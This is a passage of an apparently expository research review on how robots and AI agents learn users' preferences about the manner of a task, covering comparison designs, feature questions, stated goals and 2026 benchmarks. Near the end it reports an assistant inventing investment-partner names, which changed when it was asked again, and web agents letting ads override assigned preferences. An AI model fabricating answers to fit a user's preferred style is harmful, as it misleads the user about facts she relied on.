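Suppose the robot can take a safe road or cross the pedestrian zone twice, and can arrive after 20 or 26 minutes. With the usual penalties of 1 point per minute and 4 per crossing, the returns are −20 for the safe and early plan, −26 for safe and late, −28 for unsafe and early, and −34 for unsafe and late. The four plans form six pairs:

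| Pair | Lead of the better plan | What a choice can show |
|---|---|---|
| Safe early, unsafe early | 8 | Whether the manner matters when the parcel is early |
| Safe late, unsafe late | 8 | Whether the manner matters when the parcel is late |
| Safe early, safe late | 6 | Whether the arrival time matters on the safe road |
| Unsafe early, unsafe late | 6 | Whether the arrival time matters through the zone |
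| Safe late, unsafe early | 2 | Whether avoiding two crossings is worth six minutes |
| Safe early, unsafe late | 14 | Only that at least one of the two matters |

The first two pairs are fixed-result tests, and the next two hold the manner fixed and vary the result. Only the fifth pair, the original choice between routes A and B, measures the trade-off.

But the fifth pair isn't enough by itself. A user who ignores crossings picks the unsafe early plan, and so does a user who minds crossings but cares more about the six minutes. The first pair separates these two users, because only the one who minds crossings has a preference there.

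A crossed design, which includes every combination, contains each kind of isolating pair twice, so the tester can check whether the dislike of crossings depends on the arrival time. Choice frequencies are a slow way to check this when one plan is much better. With a lead of 8, the user picks the worse plan about 3 times in 10,000, and with a lead of 6, about 25 times. It is quicker to find out how many extra minutes the user would accept to avoid the zone, first when the parcel would otherwise be early and then when it would be late anyway.

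Some of the four plans may not exist. If the fastest safe road takes 26 minutes, no plan is both safe and early. The robot can make an unsafe plan late by waiting at the depot, but it can't make a safe plan early without driving faster, which would change the manner. The three remaining plans still include one pair that isolates the manner, one that isolates the arrival time and one that measures the trade-off, so the tester loses only the check on whether the two attributes interact. Losing the safe late plan or the unsafe early one would be worse, because the trade-off pair needs both.

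Other combinations are impossible on any map. If the back door opens onto an alley, no plan can reach it without using the alley. Similarly, the robot in the study by Narcomey and colleagues couldn't close an open cupboard without operating it. A tester can ask the user to imagine a safe shortcut, but a user who doesn't believe in it may answer as if only the real roads existed.

### Questions about one attribute

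Whole plans are hard to compare when they have many attributes. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) proposes local questions, which mention only a few attributes. A tester might ask, "Other things being equal, should the robot cross the zone once or not at all?" The answer holds for every plan unless other attributes affect how much the user minds crossings. The question then has to specify those attributes. For example, if the user minds crossings more at lunchtime but equally in all weathers, the question must give the time of day but can leave out the weather.

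Local questions can also measure steps within one attribute. Suppose the user is indifferent between one crossing for certain and a coin toss between none and two. The second crossing is then as bad as the first. But such questions can't show how many extra minutes the user would accept to avoid a crossing. Braziunas and Boutilier call questions about full outcomes "unavoidable" for putting the attributes on a common scale. According to *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), however, the tester needs the values of only two full outcomes for each group of interacting attributes.

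### Letting the robot choose the pair

A robot can also choose its own questions by calculating which pair of plans would yield the most informative answer. The choice of pairs matters because later answers tend to add less than earlier ones, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out.

A popular method, volume removal, looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that showing the user two identical plans is an optimal question by this standard. They recommend maximising information gain instead:

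information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the user's own uncertainty when answering.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a user's penalty for a crossing being 1 point or 5. If it shows routes A and B, a user with the lower penalty picks A 98% of the time and a user with the higher penalty picks B 98% of the time. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit and the user's is 0.13, so the question provides 0.87 bits of information. If the robot shows route A twice, both uncertainties are 1 bit and the question provides no information. Both questions get the same score under volume removal, which depends only on how evenly the robot expects the answers to split.

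Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on 15 people with simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, and people found the information-gain questions easier. In two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those answers. Before starting, the participants ranked the features in order of importance, which probably made them more consistent than most users would be.

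A pair with high information gain may still differ in several attributes. Bıyık and colleagues therefore describe an optional rule that reduces a question's penalty when the pair differs mainly in one feature. If a pair differs by 0.9 in crossings and 0.1 in minutes, on comparable scales, the reduction is 0.8. If it differs by 0.9 and 0.8, the reduction is only 0.1, so the robot will choose this pair over the first only if it is expected to give at least 0.7 bits more information. The robot stops asking when no remaining question is expected to give enough information to outweigh its penalty. They tried the rule only on simulated users. It would help a robot find fixed-result pairs, but a tester would have to turn it off to measure a trade-off, which requires two differences at once. The robot can isolate only features that are on its list.

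Fixed-result tests also work better if users can answer "about equal". In the model that Bıyık and colleagues use, when both plans take equally long, someone who doesn't care about crossings gives this answer 46% of the time and picks each plan 27% of the time. Someone with the usual dislike of crossings picks the safe plan more than 99.9% of the time. So one question identifies the indifferent user 73% of the time, compared with 50% if users must choose a plan. The option also seems to make answering easier. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), people found comparisons with an "about equal" option slightly easier than rating their preference on a scale.

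### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison with a second question: which feature was most responsible for your preference? In their model, people are more likely to name a feature if it accounts for more of the difference between the two plans. The probability that the user names crossings is

e^(β × 8) / (e^(β × 8) + e^(β × 6))

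if the crossings account for 8 points and the minutes for 6. The number β describes how reliably people name the right feature. With β at 1, the user names crossings 88% of the time.

The second question adds little in the trade-off pair, because the choice already shows which attribute outweighed the other. It is more useful when both attributes favour the same plan. Choosing the safe early plan over the unsafe late one doesn't show which attribute matters more to the user, but the user's explanation does. An explanation could even separate attributes that always occur together, like the crossings and wrong-way driving in the earlier example, which no number of comparisons could do. However, the learner must assume that people know which feature influenced them and that its own value of β is right.

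Basu and colleagues tested the method on ten students, who taught a simulated car to drive. Each student answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with the extra feature question. The students then watched the two resulting cars in ten new situations, and 74% of the time they preferred the one trained with feature answers. Part of that car's advantage may come from having up to twice as many answers to learn from.

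In a pilot study, people also made fewer mistakes in the comparisons when the extra question followed. Basu and colleagues suggest this may be because their algorithm picked pairs that differed in only a few features. They also warn that the method needs features people can understand, and people often can't understand a neural network's internal measurements. A user who names crossings in answer to the extra question also hasn't explained why crossings matter.

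### Asking for reasons in words

The Hwang study of coloured cubes showed how much a correct reason can help a learner. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also use what people leave out. If someone explains a choice by mentioning only some features, the learner treats the others as irrelevant. It then swaps the values of those other features between the two options to create new comparisons with the same winner.

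That can go wrong when the user cares about a feature that counted against the plan they chose. Suppose the user picks the 26-minute safe road over the 20-minute road through the zone and says, "It keeps away from pedestrians." The learner swaps the times to add a second comparison, in which a 20-minute safe road beats a 26-minute road through the zone. This comparison is correct, but time now counts against the winner in one comparison and for it in the other. The best fit is a weight of zero on time, so the robot will accept a detour of any length. Also asking which features counted against the chosen plan would help.

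Peng and colleagues tested their method on a game about choosing tasty mushrooms. They had 36 people follow assigned scoring rules instead of their own preferences. The learner needed fewer examples when it had descriptions in words and answers about individual features, especially if few features mattered.

Compared with people who only made choices, those who also answered a question about every feature found the task harder and more frustrating, and took longer. A third group answered those questions and also wrote descriptions, but didn't differ significantly from the people who only made choices. Extra writing is unlikely to have made the task easier, and each group had only 12 people, so this result may be due to chance.

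### Stating the goal first

The tester can also ask for the goal directly and then compare only plans that reach it. If the user says that the parcel must be at the front door by three, both plans in every pair can deliver it there by then, and the learner only has to learn how the user wants it done. However, these choices will not show how much the user cares about the manner compared with the goal, such as whether the user would accept a late parcel to keep the robot out of the zone.

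This depends on people being able to state their goal. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed videos of a robot or a self-driving car to people without AI expertise and asked them to specify an objective that would produce the same behaviour. Each person did this in two ways, by listing the facts that should be true at the end and by assigning points to combinations of facts and actions.

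| Study | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 15 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos that highlight when a fact becomes false | 5 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Points for facts only, one task | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The most common mistake was to include an intermediate step in the goal, which treats a means as part of the end. For example, people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot puts the suitcase down before it finishes. That goal is unachievable, because the suitcase can't be both in the robot's hand and on the floor. Highlighting when facts stopped being true seems to have helped, although five people are too few to be sure. A tester could also read the list back and ask which items must still be true when the robot has finished.

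People nevertheless preferred to specify goals. Specifying goals took them 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for rewards, and they rated the workload at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards. Their task was to reproduce a behaviour they had seen, so the study doesn't show how well people can state their own goals.

A goal also leaves open most of how it should be achieved. Rani and colleagues point out that if a planner always takes the shortest plan that achieves the goal, no goal can make it take an avoidable detour. A user who wants the detour has to state that preference separately.

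| Way of asking | What it can identify | Cost to the person | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same result, different manner | Whether the manner matters | One choice, easy if the manner matters much | The pair may be impossible to build |
| Better result against better manner | How much result the manner is worth | One choice, hard if the plans are nearly equal | A weak preference can look like none |
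| One attribute at a time | Preferences within that attribute | Less to read | There is no common scale |
| Which feature mattered | Relative importance of features | One more answer per pair | People may name the wrong feature |
| Reasons in words | Which features matter | Writing a sentence or two | The learner may ignore features that mattered but lost |
| Goal stated separately | What the result has to include | Listing facts | People may include intermediate steps |

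A tester can combine these questions. If the user has listed the goal and checked it, the robot can use fixed-result pairs to find out which features of the manner matter, and then trade-off pairs to find out how much they matter. Feature questions are most useful for attributes that no available pair can separate. To learn whether the user cares about the manner for its own sake, the tester still has to rule out its possible consequences as the reason, one by one.

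### The same task done in different ways

In 2026, several groups built tests in which an AI system has to do the same task in different ways for different people. In most of these tests, researchers chose the preferences.

*Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that operate phone apps. Eight annotators role-played users who put privacy first and users who put convenience first, and recorded both ways of doing each of 151 tasks, such as shopping or opening a link. The privacy recordings often contain extra steps, such as refusing a permission or logging out.

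The TIPO method lines up the two recordings step by step and gives more weight to steps that matter for privacy. It ignores places where the preferred recording has no step. This avoids learning from padding, but the model also learns nothing directly from steps that the preferred user leaves out.

The researchers compared TIPO with an untrained model and six other training methods. TIPO scored 46.2 on a measure of how much of the wanted behaviour the model reproduced, while DPO, a standard way of training on preferred and rejected examples, scored 31.9. Both matched about 65% of the recorded steps. The untrained model scored 40.7, more than any of the other six trained models, because it favoured convenience for everyone, which suited one of the two users.

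TIPO produced clearly different plans for the two users on 66.7% of the test tasks, compared with 63.0% for the best alternatives. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that there were 27 test tasks and that TIPO was ahead by only one task.

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar benchmark for simulated robot arms, with 312 tasks and 37 preferences that the researchers defined in advance. A robot might have to put down a mug while keeping away from part of the table, or with the handle facing outwards. The benchmark scores task success and preference satisfaction separately, but satisfying the preference counts only if the task succeeds.

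The strongest of six existing models completed 97.6% of tasks that came with no preference. It completed all the tasks that came with a preference about how to carry out a particular action, such as placing the mug, but satisfied those preferences at a rate of only 25%. After training on demonstrations, a version of this model completed 85% of tasks across all kinds of preference and satisfied the preferences at a rate of 82%.

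One part of LIBERO-PeRM uses a crossed design, with no preference, preference A, preference B, or both. After learning A and B separately, the model satisfied both together in 25% of attempts. The researchers then trained it on A alone and on A and B together, and asked it to follow B alone. It completed the task in 37.5% of attempts but never satisfied B, even though B could be identified from the data as what the combined demonstrations add to A. So a design that makes a preference identifiable doesn't guarantee that a particular learner will find it.

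These benchmarks fix the goal of the task but not the whole result. Logging out of an account on a phone changes the final state, and so does leaving a mug with its handle facing outwards. Some of the preferences classed as being about execution are therefore about ends, by the definitions used here.

*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how an AI assistant deals with its user during a task, such as how often it asks for confirmation. A language model plays the user and indirectly expresses one of 31 assigned preferences. *PrefIx* tested each of four assistants under two conditions. In the first, the assistant received generic instructions. In the second, it saw a sample of earlier interaction and was told to infer the user's preferences from it. The average score for matching the preference was 3.28 out of 5 in the first condition and 3.88 in the second. The gain ranged from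 4% for Kimi K2 to 32% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The two conditions differ in both the history and the instructions, so the experiment can't show whether the history or the instructions helped. The four models also served as the judges. Five volunteers checked 20 interactions, and their ratings of how well the assistant matched the preference correlated at 0.75 with the models' ratings.

An agent may also be given a preference and still make choices that don't follow it. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested four web agents on 14 tasks, using copies of real websites. The agents were assigned one of 12 values or preferences, or none. Without this guidance, they tended to take the shortest path. With it, they used relevant search filters more, but discounts and advertisements often overrode the preference. Someone who saw only those choices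 could conclude that the user had asked for a bargain.

### Does the preference carry over to another task?

A system can do well on a familiar task without having learned a preference about means. It may have memorised which lane to take at a certain fork, or learned to value an outcome that the preferred means happens to produce on that task. On a new task, these may no longer lead to the behaviour the user prefers. Suppose the robot has learned to avoid the pedestrian zone when it carries parcels, and now has to drive back to the depot empty. A user who worried about the parcel no longer has a reason to avoid the zone, but one who objects to robots among pedestrians still does.

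This makes transfer a stronger test than another round of the same task, but only if someone has established that the preference should carry over. For example, if the user was worried about the parcel, a robot that still avoids the zone when it isn't carrying one has learned the wrong preference.

Transfer is also much harder. When Li, Tang and colleagues kept the task and the preference but changed the layout of the scene, task success fell from 85% to 37% and satisfaction from 82% to 28%. Most of the drop in satisfaction came from failing the task, since average satisfaction among successful attempts fell only from 97% to 76%. When the task changed as well as the layout, both scores remained low even with more training data.

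*ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) tests transfer with preferences that real people expressed in their own work. It uses three months of conversations between the AI assistants in a reading app and two users, one of whom co-wrote the study. Each user marked passages in which they had corrected the assistant, or told it how they liked to work, in a way that should apply to future tasks. For each passage, the user then decided separately whether another task should follow the same standard without the user restating it. This produced 66 cases.

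Three language models answered the questions in the new tasks under five conditions. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 0 if the answer ignored or contradicted the preference, 1 if it followed it superficially and 2 if the preference changed the substance of the answer. The average scores were:

| What the model received besides the new task | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen-Max | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
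| Nothing | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Its own summary of the preference, to apply always | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| The same summary, to apply if relevant | 1.11 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Notes from mem0, a separate memory system | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

Averaged over the three models, the whole conversation raised the score by 0.20 and the summary raised it by 0.24, a difference within the range of chance. Asking the models to apply the summary only if relevant lowered all three scores, although the preference was relevant in every case. The models also didn't have to find the right conversation among three months of others, because the researchers had selected it.

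A preference can get lost when a model summarises a conversation. While reading about the prices of AI models, one user asked how usage was distributed across companies. The assistant proposed an analysis of market shares and of how far to trust each source. The user replied that what mattered was who was using these models and how. All three models summarised the conversation as a wish for reliable data, which the assistant had brought up, and left out the user's point. Six weeks later, the same user asked about a hiring platform for AI agents. When told to apply its summary, DeepSeek V4 Flash discussed the credibility of the numbers.

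In a more successful case, the other user had said she wanted to turn her reading into general frameworks for judgment, supported by examples. Later she asked for the pros and cons of an investment structure. An answer written without the summary of her earlier preference listed advantages and disadvantages. With the summary, DeepSeek V4 Flash organised the same facts by who bears the risk and who has control, and explained when each judgment would change. The average score rose from 0.17 to 1.33.

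The improvement came with more fabricated evidence, which the judge found in 5.8% of answers without memory, 10.1% with the whole conversation and 10.4% with the summary that the model always had to apply. These rates may be too high, because in a check of 30 answers the judge found serious failures of any kind in 12, while two human raters found them in 4 and 3. Many of the 30 answers were chosen because the judge had flagged them. The check was too small to show whether the judge's errors affected the comparison between conditions.

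One example suggests how a preference about manner could encourage fabrication. A user had told the assistant to give her a name instead of explaining how to look it up. Later she asked which partner at an investment firm had led each of about fifteen investments. The material did not contain this information. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had the whole earlier conversation, named a partner for every company, and when asked again, it gave different names for several of them. It received the full 2 points on the preference for direct answers. The answer followed the user's preferred manner but did not serve her end, which was to learn who had led the investments.
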